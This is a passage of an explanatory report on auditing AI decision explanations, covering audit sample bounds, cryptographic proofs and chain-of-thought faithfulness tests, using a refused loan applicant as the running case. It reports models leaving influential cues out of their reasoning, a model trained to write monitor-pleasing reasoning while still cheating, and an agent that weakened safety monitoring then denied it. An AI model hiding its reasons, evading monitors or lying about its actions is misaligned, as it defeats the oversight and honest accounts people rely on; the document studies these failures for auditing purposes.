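To judge the company's explanations as a whole, the investigator sets a limit, γ, on local loss and estimates the share of explanations that reach or exceed it. An average would be less informative. One company's explanations might each be wrong for 5% of the people they cover. Another company might give perfect explanations to 90% of applicants and explanations no better than a coin toss to the rest. Both have an average loss of 5%, but with a limit of 20%, the first company has no bad explanations and the second has 10%.

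The investigator can measure local loss only by looking at other people in the same region. If the region covers 2% of applicants, a random sample of 100 applicants will include about two people from it. To see 100 people from the region, she needs a sample of about 5,000. The number of cases she needs is therefore roughly proportional to 1/λ.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that she can't avoid this with a cleverer method. For any method, there is some model and some set of explanations with locality λ for which she will misjudge the share of bad explanations at least a third of the time, unless she has more than

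c ÷ (ε × λ^(1 − c′ε))

cases. Here ε is the error she will tolerate, and c and c′ are constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the requirement grows almost as fast as 1/λ. The constant in their proof is small, 1/2,592, so 1/λ is a guide to how the requirement grows and not an exact number of cases.

An investigator who sees too few people in any one region might still combine weak evidence from thousands of regions. Ruling this out was the difficult part of the proof. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did this by constructing models for which a handful of cases from a region gives her no information at all.

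They also describe an audit that works when the regions are large enough. The investigator splits her cases into two groups and uses the second to test the explanations in the first. Ignoring constants and logarithms, she needs about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

cases, where ε₂ is the error she allows in the final share and ε₁ is the relative error she allows in the limit γ. Suppose γ is 20%, ε₁ is 25% and ε₂ is 5 percentage points. If every region covers at least 5% of applicants, this gives 400 + 8,000, or 8,400 cases, which a large employer might have. If the smallest region covers one applicant in 59,000, it gives about 24 million.

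Even simple models can produce regions that small. In one example, the cases lie on three thin shells, one inside another. The model accepts every case on the inner and outer shells and rejects every case on the middle one. An explanation for a case on the outer shell has to separate accepted cases from rejected ones with a straight cut. Because the shells are curved, the cut puts many cases on the wrong side over a large region.

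Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, with d factors, the explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases. Each additional factor cuts that maximum coverage by two-thirds.

| Factors | Most that a reasonably accurate explanation can cover | Random cases needed to see about 100 in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 8,100 |
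| 11 | 1 in 59,049 | 5.9 million |
| 21 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 350 billion |

The last figure is over 40 times the number of people alive, and many credit datasets have about 20 factors. The paper concludes that groups of users can never guarantee that a provider's explanations are sound, and that the only remedy is an auditor with more access to the model. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), a later theoretical paper whose results also apply to auditing Anchors, supports this negative conclusion.

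The lower bound is about the worst case, so the results don't show that every explanation is impossible to audit. An ordinary credit model may be much easier to audit than the one that defeats a given method. The onion is also only an example, and if a model is a weighted sum, one rule can cover everybody. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that Anchors can give auditable explanations for data with few factors.

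The analysis leaves out SHAP because its scores don't come with a clear region or rule to compare with the model. This lack counts against SHAP, because an explanation that implies nothing about anyone else's decision gives the investigator less to refute.

Passing the audit wouldn't prove that an explanation was faithful either. Suppose everyone in a region who uses a certain bank branch also lives in a flagged postcode. A rule about branches and a rule about postcodes would then match the model's decisions equally well and have the same local loss.

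### When the investigator can choose the cases

The most important restriction is that the investigator can't choose her cases. If she could submit her own, she could make up applicants in the region she wants to test instead of waiting for real ones to turn up there. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of misjudging the local loss by Δ or more after n cases is at most 2e^(−2Δ²n). She therefore needs 738 cases to get within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether the region covers 2% of applicants or one in 3.5 billion. But she has to know what realistic applicants in that region look like, or she'll be testing the model on people who couldn't exist.

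Truthful explanations can reduce the work further. In *XAudit*, Yadav and colleagues tested this on decision trees, models that use a series of questions to reach a decision, with each answer determining which branch to follow. The explanation for a decision is the list of questions that led to it. If the suspected factor isn't on the list, the investigator changes one of the other answers to explore another branch. With the largest tree they trained on credit data, she would need 54 queries on average to discover that the tree used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

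Explanations from Anchors help less reliably. If the explanation is true, the investigator knows the decision for everyone in the box without querying the model, but in the worst case she learns nothing new about the model from this. With typical explanations, she could learn a weighted-sum model of income data with fewer than half as many queries.

These savings disappear if she has to check whether the explanations are true. Estimating how often an Anchors rule holds takes about 18,000 queries for a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence. Without explanations, if a factor changes the decision in 1% of pairs, she can expect to find one of those pairs by testing about 300 at random. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring Anchors when the provider is likely to lie, and Bordt and colleagues give similar advice.

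All these tests depend on the provider returning its model's real decisions. Yadav and colleagues admit that if every answer comes from a different model, the investigator cannot tell. They suggest that the provider could give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer her queries instead.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) finds that a provider may be able to hide unfairness from an ordinary audit by giving just a few false answers. The paper proposes a procedure that keeps the provider from knowing which cases the auditor is testing, and so from tailoring its answers to them.

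*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists further defences, such as comparing the provider's answers with what the auditor already knows or with an independent source. An investigator who has collected old decision letters can do the first by resubmitting the same cases and checking whether the decisions match. The paper also warns that an auditor may be working with the provider, and proposes checking each auditor's new reports against that auditor's history.

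### Sealing the model and proving the method

Cryptography can tie an answer to a particular model while keeping the model secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a system for a bank and an applicant who don't trust each other. The system combines two established techniques.

The first is a commitment, a short string of characters that the bank computes from the model's weights and publishes. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't later find a different model that fits it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A false statement has only a negligible chance of passing the check.

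The system works as follows:

1. Before it takes any applications, the bank commits to its model's weights. It also publishes or commits to the settings for LIME, such as how many altered copies to make and how much the nearest ones count. The model's layout is public.
2. An applicant submits her details and a random number. The software adds her number to one that the bank committed to earlier, and uses the total to generate the altered copies. Neither side can pick copies that suit it.
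3. The bank runs the model on her details and on the copies, then fits LIME's weighted sum. It sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof.
4. Her software checks the proof against the published commitment. If the proof passes, the decision came from the sealed model and the bank followed the prescribed method.

Proving every step of LIME would take too long, so the system relies on the fact that a solution can be easier to check than to find. To show that its weighted sum fits best, the bank also supplies a solution to a companion problem. The value of that solution is a lower limit for every possible weighted sum. If the bank's result is almost at that limit, it can hardly be improved.

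On a server with 64 processors, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. When an applicant is far from the pass mark, LIME has nothing to explain because nearly all the altered copies of that applicant get the same decision. A variant called BorderLIME looks for the nearest case with the opposite decision and explains that one instead. Its proof took 4.85 minutes to generate and 0.30 seconds to check, and was 18.3 kilobytes in size.

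The models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and fewer than a thousand weights, and each explanation used only 300 altered copies.

This is much better for the applicant than pooling letters, because she can check her own explanation in a fraction of a second without anyone else's data. The bank also can't change its model or LIME's settings to suit her case. But unless a regulator prescribes the settings, the bank can still choose ones that generally favor it.

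The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the sealed model, but not that LIME's output is a faithful reason for the decision. The weighted sum with the best fit may still fit badly, and ExpProof doesn't prove how well it matches the model. The proof already covers the model's decisions on the altered copies, so the bank could probably also prove how many of those decisions the weighted sum reproduces.

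The proof leaves other gaps that are harder to close. If a model uses bank branches as a stand-in for postcodes, LIME may correctly give the branch a large weight, and the proof will pass even though the explanation doesn't reveal the stand-in. The proof also can't show that the data on file are correct, or that an employee followed the model's recommendation.

It also does not rule out that the bank built a model whose explanations look innocent. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof of training as a remedy. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) defines this as a proof that the provider trained the model correctly on a dataset it has committed to, without revealing anything else about the model or the dataset.

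Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model can pass a cryptographic audit and still behave very differently on new cases. They recommend testing the model on data independent of both the model and its training data. An investigator should therefore keep her test cases secret until the provider has committed to its model.

### Proofs about larger models

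*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, the closest successor to ExpProof. PANDA proves something about a model's decisions rather than its explanations: it can show that a sealed model makes the same decision for every case within a set distance of a given one. One of the paper's examples is a hospital whose model should give a patient the same risk level even if someone mistypes her symptoms.

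An investigator could test thousands of random cases in a region and still miss an exception, but such a proof covers every case there. In principle, a bank could use one to show that no combination of changes to the forbidden factors would have reversed a refusal, even if there were too many combinations to test.

PANDA works through the network one layer at a time, calculating upper and lower limits on the values each unit can take as the input varies across the region. At the end, it checks whether the limits allow a different decision. The provider does this calculation first and then proves that the limits are valid. Zhong and colleagues showed that, for networks with curved functions, checking four points per unit is enough, so there is no need to check infinitely many.

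The largest networks tested had 2.9 million weights and classified images of handwritten digits. Proofs took less than six minutes to generate and about 10 to 14 seconds to check. An earlier system for the same kind of proof could handle only about 100 weights.

The published times come from a simplified implementation that leaves out the zero-knowledge versions of the protocols. Zhong and colleagues estimate that including them would make proving slower by only a small constant factor. The proof applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers, so it doesn't strictly guarantee anything about the original. PANDA also can't prove every true claim, so if a bank fails to produce a proof, the investigator can't conclude that its claim was false.

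None of this is practical yet for large language models, which can have billions of weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that even a more basic task, proving that a given output came from a given model, would add delays and computing costs far beyond what is commercially viable for the most advanced models. None of the four vendors it studied offers such proofs.

A commitment without a proof takes much less computation, and it is enough if somebody the provider doesn't control can eventually examine the model. Suppose a company commits to each version before using it. If a court later orders the company to give the weights to an expert, or if assessors already work on its premises, the expert or assessors can check the weights against the commitment. They can then run their own tests on the right model, so they don't need a proof about LIME.

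Investigators would still have to confirm that the model the company committed to made the disputed decision, since the company could have used another. Running the applicant's file through the committed model again is a good check for a scoring model, but it gives weaker evidence for a language model, whose answers vary between runs.

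## Testing the reasoning a model writes before it answers

If the bank uses a language model, its records may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before it recommended a refusal. Suppose the model wrote that the applicant's debts are high for her income and that the bank's policy is to be cautious in such cases. The bank can offer this reasoning as its explanation. The reasoning has one advantage over a letter, which is that the model computed its answer from text that included it. But the applicant's flagged postcode was also in the file, and it could have changed the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

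Researchers often trust such reasoning. Barez and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts by how heavily they relied on it as an account of the model. Of these, 21.7% made claims that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Most of those papers used the reasoning in their methods, for example to diagnose a model's mistakes, and 3.1% of the 1,000 based a safety argument on it. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. The count is rough because they gave GPT-4o only excerpts of each paper, and an earlier version of the study, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), reported 244 papers instead of 217.

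### Adding a cue

The most common check is the hint test, which adds a cue to a question and looks at whether a model that follows the cue says so:

1. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say B.
2. She asks it again with a cue that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. She keeps only the cases in which the answer moves to D. If the model sticks with B, it has no influence to admit.
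4. She counts how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models a cue without words by reordering the options in the prompt so that the right answer always came in the same position, such as B. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the order.

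Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of cue on newer models trained to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a cue, its reasoning mentioned the cue about 25% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was about 39%. The reasoning that left out the cue was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Young put 498 questions to each model, with and without cues, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the option the cue pointed to. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely predicted this share, but the type of cue made a large difference. The reasoning acknowledged the cue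 79.4% of the time when it was a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young gives three likely reasons: the new cues were blunter, the company hosting the model may have updated it, and the two studies defined an acknowledgment differently.

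The definition of an acknowledgment can greatly change the result. Young classified the same 10,276 cases by two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue, which gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 69.7%. The second counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as an acknowledgment and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models, which gave a rate of 82.6%. For the professor cue, the rate was 53.9% by the first method, among the lowest of any cue, and 97.3% by the second, the highest of all. The disagreement probably comes from reasoning that names the professor and then argues for the professor's answer on other grounds. A reader could fairly say that such reasoning admits the cue's influence or that it hides it.

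### Results on recent commercial models

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025. Their reasoning mentioned the cue in 20.7% of trials overall, including 2% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The overall figure makes disclosure look rarer than it is, because it includes trials in which the cue didn't influence the answer and there was nothing to disclose.

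Mehta's attempts to fix the problem are more useful to an investigator. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Ordering them to report any hints raised the reporting rate to 100%, but in a separate set of 220 trials with no hint, the models appeared to report one 68.2% of the time. Some of those reports may be false detections, because the software searched for words such as "hint" and could have counted "I see no hints here" as a report. The order also made the models less accurate and more likely to follow the hints, so an investigator who adds such an order to a replay is no longer testing the behaviour that produced the original decision.

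Including DeepSeek-R1's score from Mehta and one from an earlier study by Chua and Evans, which Barez and colleagues cite, the same model now has five published rates:

| Source | What counted | DeepSeek-R1's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Acknowledgment, where the model followed the cue | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Mention of the cue | 59% |
| Young, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Reasoning that depended on the cue, where the model followed it | 74.8% |
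| Young, phrases and panel | A telltale phrase or the panel's vote, where the model followed the cue | 94.8% |
| Mehta | Any mention, whether or not the model followed the cue | 32.3% |

A provider that wanted to reassure a court could quote 94.8%, and an opponent could quote 32.3%. Neither would be making anything up.

The LessWrong post *Hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on …* reports hint tests on models up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and on models from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning for all of these models, so a hint missing from the summary may still appear in the full reasoning.

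The post also found that models acknowledge a cue more often when it points to a wrong answer than when it points to the right one. An earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 by Cornish and Rogers found the same asymmetry. Young reports that, on logic puzzles, the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. One possible reason is that a wrong cue conflicts with the model's own reasoning, and the model has to write something to resolve the conflict. Young and Mehta used only cues that pointed to wrong answers, so their rates may overstate how often a model would acknowledge a cue in a case like the applicant's, where the postcode and the debts both point towards refusal.

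### Reasoning text and final answers

The bank might hand over only the model's final recommendation, with whatever justification it contains, and keep the reasoning back. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much this hides. The study searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the cue, in 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models had chosen the option the cue suggested:

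| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case. Its reasoning contained the words 93% of the time, but not one of its 819 final answers did.

The word search misses paraphrases, as Young points out. It can also produce false matches, because the lists include ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent" that a model might use without referring to the cue. But the gap is too wide and too one-sided for these errors to explain all of it. An investigator who reads only the final answer will miss influences that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

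### Cutting and rewording the reasoning

A hint test checks whether the written reasoning leaves out a reason. To find out whether the model used the reasons it did write, an experimenter can alter the text and have the model answer again. She can cut the reasoning off halfway, insert a mistake, or replace all of it with three dots. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the part she changed. She can also paraphrase the reasoning. If the model relies on what the sentences mean, the answer should stay the same, and a changed answer suggests that something in the exact wording mattered.

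Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran these tests on Anthropic's models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. How much a model depended on its reasoning varied greatly with the task. It also varied with size, and a model with 13 billion weights depended on its reasoning more than much smaller or much larger ones did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined this result on other models, and its title suggests one reason for caution. A capable model can answer an easy question without written reasoning, so deleting the reasoning won't change its answer, and the model will look unfaithful because it is good at the task.

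*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied the idea to newer models, one reasoning step at a time. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1 needed 91% to 93% of their steps in mathematics, but only 36% to 40% when judging whether a text's tone was positive or negative. The paper attributes the high mathematics scores to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. Assessing a loan application is probably more like judging tone than solving an equation, so a bank shouldn't assume the mathematics figures apply to its lending decisions.

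Deleting a step can leave the answer unchanged even if the model relied on that step. Models often have several ways to reach the same answer, and when an experimenter blocks one, the model can use another. Similarly, the loan applicant who scored 39 was still refused when either her extra debt or her postcode flag was removed, but not when both were. Deletion can also change the answer when the model did not rely on the step. A text with a sentence missing may be unlike anything the model would write itself, and the answer may change only because the text is strange. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a way to tell whether an answer changed for this reason or because the model relied on the deleted step.

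Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid editing the text at all. They stop the model's recorded reasoning just before a step, let the model continue from there 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. Then they do the same from just after the step. The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is

A = Q − V

where V is the chance of the original answer before the step and Q the chance after it.

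Suppose the investigator restarts the bank's model 50 times just before it writes that the applicant's debts are high, and it refuses her in 20 of those runs. When the investigator restarts it 50 times just after that sentence, it refuses her in 45. The sentence raised the chance of a refusal from 40% to 90%, an increase of 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. The investigator now knows that writing this sentence moved the model towards refusal in this case.

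An investigator cannot tell which remarks affected a model's answer just by reading its reasoning, because remarks that look equally important can have very different effects. In one geometry problem, a small model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its answer, while the second raised that chance from about 52% to about 94% because it uncovered a sign error.

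Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered. Fewer than 2% of the steps in the main test set did, and the best of these models scored only a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained specially for the task reached about half the maximum on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% when the answer was right. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematics, so larger models' reasoning about loans may be easier to read, but there is no evidence of that yet.

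This method can give a score of zero to a step that the refusal depends on. If the model was always going to write that sentence about debt, restarting it just before the sentence makes no difference. A zero therefore doesn't prove that her debts were irrelevant. To find out whether they mattered, the investigator has to change the debts in the file.

Du and colleagues also combined their method with a hint test, on 100 stories in which the model had to judge whether someone had behaved badly. At least one reasoning step affected the answer in 58% of responses without a cue, but in only 15% of those with one. In most responses with a cue, the answer was already fixed before the model wrote the first line, and even a sentence that mentioned the cue did not affect it.

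### Asking mirrored questions

Hint tests use artificial cues, and critics can object that real loan files don't contain remarks from Stanford professors. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions instead. They asked models whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that says yes to both has contradicted itself, so at least one of its two arguments must be flawed.

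The researchers built 7,400 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. To exclude ordinary mistakes, they counted a pair only if at least 15 of its 20 answers were the same, the model leaned towards yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and the wrong answers matched that lean. A model that meets all three conditions seems to favour one of the two words regardless of the facts.

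The arguments often looked sound on their own. When asked to compare the release dates of two films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes in all 25 runs, and it also answered yes in 23 of 25 runs when the question was reversed. It supported both answers by giving one of the films different release dates. In other cases, a model measured a city by its official limits in one answer and by its wider urban area in the other.

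The rates fell sharply between versions of the paper. An earlier version reported contradictions of this kind in 16.3% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1, and at least 3.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. In the current version, the highest rate for a model in commercial use is 13%, for GPT-4o-mini. The rate is 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The earlier version noted that many of the contradictory pairs were ambiguous, and a model can reasonably read an ambiguous question in two ways.

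The wording of a question may also explain some of what remains, by affecting which facts the model recalls. The model may then reason honestly from bad facts. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out, but they think it unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the models before any reasoning began.

An investigator can test the bank's model without planting anything in the file by asking whether the bank should refuse an applicant, and then whether it should accept her. If the model says yes to both, the wording affected its answers and its reasoning left that out. A rate of contradictory answers as low as 0.04% is evidence against only this kind of bias. A model that always marks people down for a flagged postcode would pass, because it would answer both questions consistently.

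### When a model has to write in order to think

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) replies that these experiments set the wrong standard. METR treats the reasoning as a scratchpad, which a model uses when a task is too long to do without writing out steps. The cues in the usual hint tests are simple enough for a model to process without writing anything, so it is unsurprising that the model doesn't mention them. Planning a sabotage takes many steps, and a model that needs the scratchpad to do it will probably leave evidence of the plan there.

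To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One hid the answer in a sum the model had to calculate from the length of a sentence, and another hid it in a brainteaser inside an email. METR first measured whether each model could solve a clue without writing any reasoning. It then attached the clues to mathematics problems the model had failed in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer meant the model had used the clue.

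METR also distinguished two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires the reasoning to include a statement that the model used the clue, while the relaxed one only requires it to show every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw a multiplication in a dream, works out 16, adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning meets only the relaxed standard, because it shows the arithmetic but doesn't mention the clue.

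METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without reasoning in writing, and found three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. It also built a detector, another language model that read the reasoning without seeing the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, which models often didn't mention.

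This is strong evidence that reasoning text can expose complicated schemes, though it has limits that METR mostly acknowledges. The models usually ignored the clues, so METR had to push them to use the clues with an unnatural prompt. Expert testers spent 119 hours trying to make models hide their reasoning, but prompts put less pressure on a model than training does. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and the model learned to write such reasoning while continuing to cheat.

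When misconduct is rare, most of the detector's flags can be wrong. If a model uses a forbidden clue in 1% of 10,000 runs, the detector will catch 99 of those 100 runs, but it will also flag 3.8% of the other 9,900, or about 376. Only about one flag in five will be right, so a flag is a reason to examine a run but doesn't prove that the model used the clue.

METR's distinction works against the investigator in the loan case, because a model can notice a flagged postcode and lean towards refusal without writing about it. The detector did well on easy clues because the mathematics was too hard for the model, so a correct answer without a proper derivation showed that it had used the clue. A loan refusal has no such gap, because the applicant does have debts, and a paragraph about them reads like a complete argument whether or not they decided the matter. The relaxed standard doesn't suit the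 applicant's investigator either. It would accept the dream, but she has to find out where the model got its reason.

### Silence and false accounts

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests overstate the problem by treating every omission as a falsehood. A model runs a huge number of calculations in parallel, and a few paragraphs can't describe them all. Reasoning that leaves out the professor may still describe other things that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete, and keep "unfaithful" for reasoning that doesn't match what the model did.

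In these terms, the bank's original letter about debts was incomplete and the one about the new job was unfaithful, but both would fail a hint test.

Zaman and Srivastava ran a standard hint test on three small models. At least 80% of the responses that followed the hint failed the test because their reasoning never mentioned it. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in those failed cases with three dots. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the models had been relying on the text they wrote. Another test, which made the models unlearn single reasoning steps, gave higher figures for some of them. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of two larger models with dots, up to 72% of the answers changed.

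They also asked whether a silent model would mention the cue if it had more chances. For each question they generated 128 responses, kept the n that followed the cue, and counted the c that acknowledged it. The chance that at least one of k responses drawn from these would acknowledge the cue is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor cue and 16 responses, Google's gemma-3-4b-it came close to 90%, though the other two small models stayed below 50%. With cues hidden in formatting or in the question's metadata, more responses made little difference.

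This is the weakest part of their case, because the formula has to rise with k if even one response mentions the cue. If 100 responses follow the cue and 10 of them mention it, the chance that a single response mentions it is 10%, but faithful@16 is 84%. Zaman and Srivastava say that luck alone doesn't explain why different cues have different curves, but a cue that models mention occasionally and one that they almost never mention would produce the same contrast. In any case, the bank refused the applicant on the basis of one piece of reasoning, so it doesn't help her that the model would probably have mentioned her postcode in at least one of 15 others.

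Their best evidence comes from measuring two effects of a cue. A cue can change the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning the model writes, which then changes the answer. To separate these effects, they give the model the question with the cue but the reasoning it wrote without the cue, and then the question without the cue but the reasoning it wrote with the cue.

In the loan case, suppose the model refuses 20% of the time when the file has no postcode flag and the reasoning comes from a run without one. Adding the flag while keeping that reasoning raises the refusal rate to 35%, a direct effect of 15 points. Leaving the flag out but inserting reasoning that the model wrote when it could see the flag raises the rate to 50%, an indirect effect of 30 points. Most of the flag's influence therefore comes through reasoning that never mentions postcodes, but perhaps says more about the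 applicant's debts.

Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind in most of their experiments with the professor cue. This result corrects a common reading of Turpin's experiment, which did not show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes that experiment as refuting the simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the reasoning. A model that argues at length for the wrong option may have chosen it because of that argument.

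But this should give an investigator little reassurance. If the flag made the model write more harshly about debt, the sentences about debt did help cause the refusal, yet the text doesn't show why they were harsh. The reasoning would pass a test of whether it affected the decision even though it omits the cause she is looking for, and software that searched it for mentions of postcodes would find nothing.

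The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to spot acknowledgments was also inaccurate. By their own reading, only 36% of the acknowledgments it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their tests on responses that contained none of the cue's words, and the conclusions held. They don't report a similar check of the figures for repeated sampling.

Leaving out a factor and stating something false are different findings, and an investigator should report them separately. How much the difference matters depends on how the text is used. Reasoning that omits a factor is just incomplete if it serves as working notes, but the omission makes it wrong once the bank presents it as its full explanation. Under US credit rules, a lender has to name every principal reason, so if the postcode was one of them, the lender has to include it even if everything the text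 says about debt is true.

### What a test result says about one decision

A published rate tells an investigator how often a model admitted certain cues in certain questions. To apply it to the applicant, she needs some idea of how likely the postcode was to matter in the first place. If she puts that chance at p, and the model mentions such an influence with probability a whenever it is present, then after reading reasoning that doesn't mention it she should put the chance at

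p × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − p × a)

This assumes that the model never mentions a postcode that made no difference. Suppose she starts at 30%. If a is 25%, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Chen's experiment, silence lowers her estimate only to 24%. If a is 75%, about DeepSeek-R1's rate with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, silence lowers it to 10%. Silence is therefore weak evidence in the first case and fairly good evidence in the second. However, both rates come from exam questions, and nobody has shown that they apply to loan decisions.

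She can do much better by testing this decision. Suppose she replays the recorded case 50 times with the postcode flag and gets 40 refusals, then 50 times without it and gets 10. At those rates, 100 runs with the flag would produce 80 refusals, at most 20 of which would have happened without it. So there is at least a 75% chance that the flag made the difference in her case. Allowing for chance variation in the 100 runs she did, that minimum is somewhere between 56% and 86%.

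If the postcode doesn't appear in the recorded reasoning, she can now report that the reasoning probably left out a decisive cause. If the reasoning includes a statement that the postcode played no part, she can report that the statement is probably false. She can't report that debt, which the reasoning does cite, had no effect on the decision. To test that, she has to restart the model from just before and just after the sentences about debt, and replay the case with smaller debts in the file.

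Suppose instead that she gets 40 refusals out of 50 both with and without the flag. The margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points, so the flag probably didn't change the chance of refusal by more than that. She can't conclude that the flag had no effect, and she can't rule out that the bank used some other factor that stands in for the postcode.

The investigator needs to run the same check whether or not the reasoning mentions the postcode. A model might write that the area is risky and then decide entirely on debt, just as a model can mention the professor's advice and then ignore it. If the refusal rate doesn't change when she removes the flag, the postcode probably didn't influence the decisions, even though it appears in the reasoning.

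All of this requires the original model and the full record. An investigator who has only the reasoning text can check it for contradictions and compare it with the file to find errors, such as a wrong figure for the applicant's debts. She can't tell which sentences led to the refusal, and Du's results suggest that asking another language model to read the text wouldn't help much.

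## Checking what a model says afterwards about its own decision

A model's chain of thought can influence its answer, but an explanation requested later can't, because the model has already decided. Suppose a caseworker at the bank types "Why did you refuse her?" below the refusal, and the model replies that her debts were too high for her income. The model produces this reply the same way it produced the refusal, by continuing the text, and has no stored account of the decision to look up.

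If the caseworker instead pastes the file and the refusal into a new conversation, the model's only information about the decision is that text. Another company's model could answer just as confidently. Asking in the original conversation is slightly better. Language models carry information from earlier words to later ones, so the reply could in principle draw on the calculations behind the refusal. But the caseworker can't tell from the reply whether it did.

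The way an investigator asks also matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that telling a model to explain its predictions can change the predictions, so an investigator should let the model decide first and ask afterwards. Models also tend to agree with the person asking, so leading questions such as "Was it her postcode?" are a poor choice. Explanations also vary between runs, just as decisions do. If the model gives debt as the reason in 30 of 50 replies and income in the other 20, the bank could quote whichever it liked. Even 50 identical replies would be weak evidence, because a model can produce the same plausible falsehood every time.

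Records may settle a dispute about what an agent did. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied it. The records showed that the denial was false. But the applicant wants to know why the model refused her, and the logs don't contain the reason. The model's reply is evidence only if something besides its wording connects it to the decision. An investigator can look for that connection by comparing the reply with the model's behavior in other cases or with the activity inside the network.

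### Using the explanation to predict other decisions

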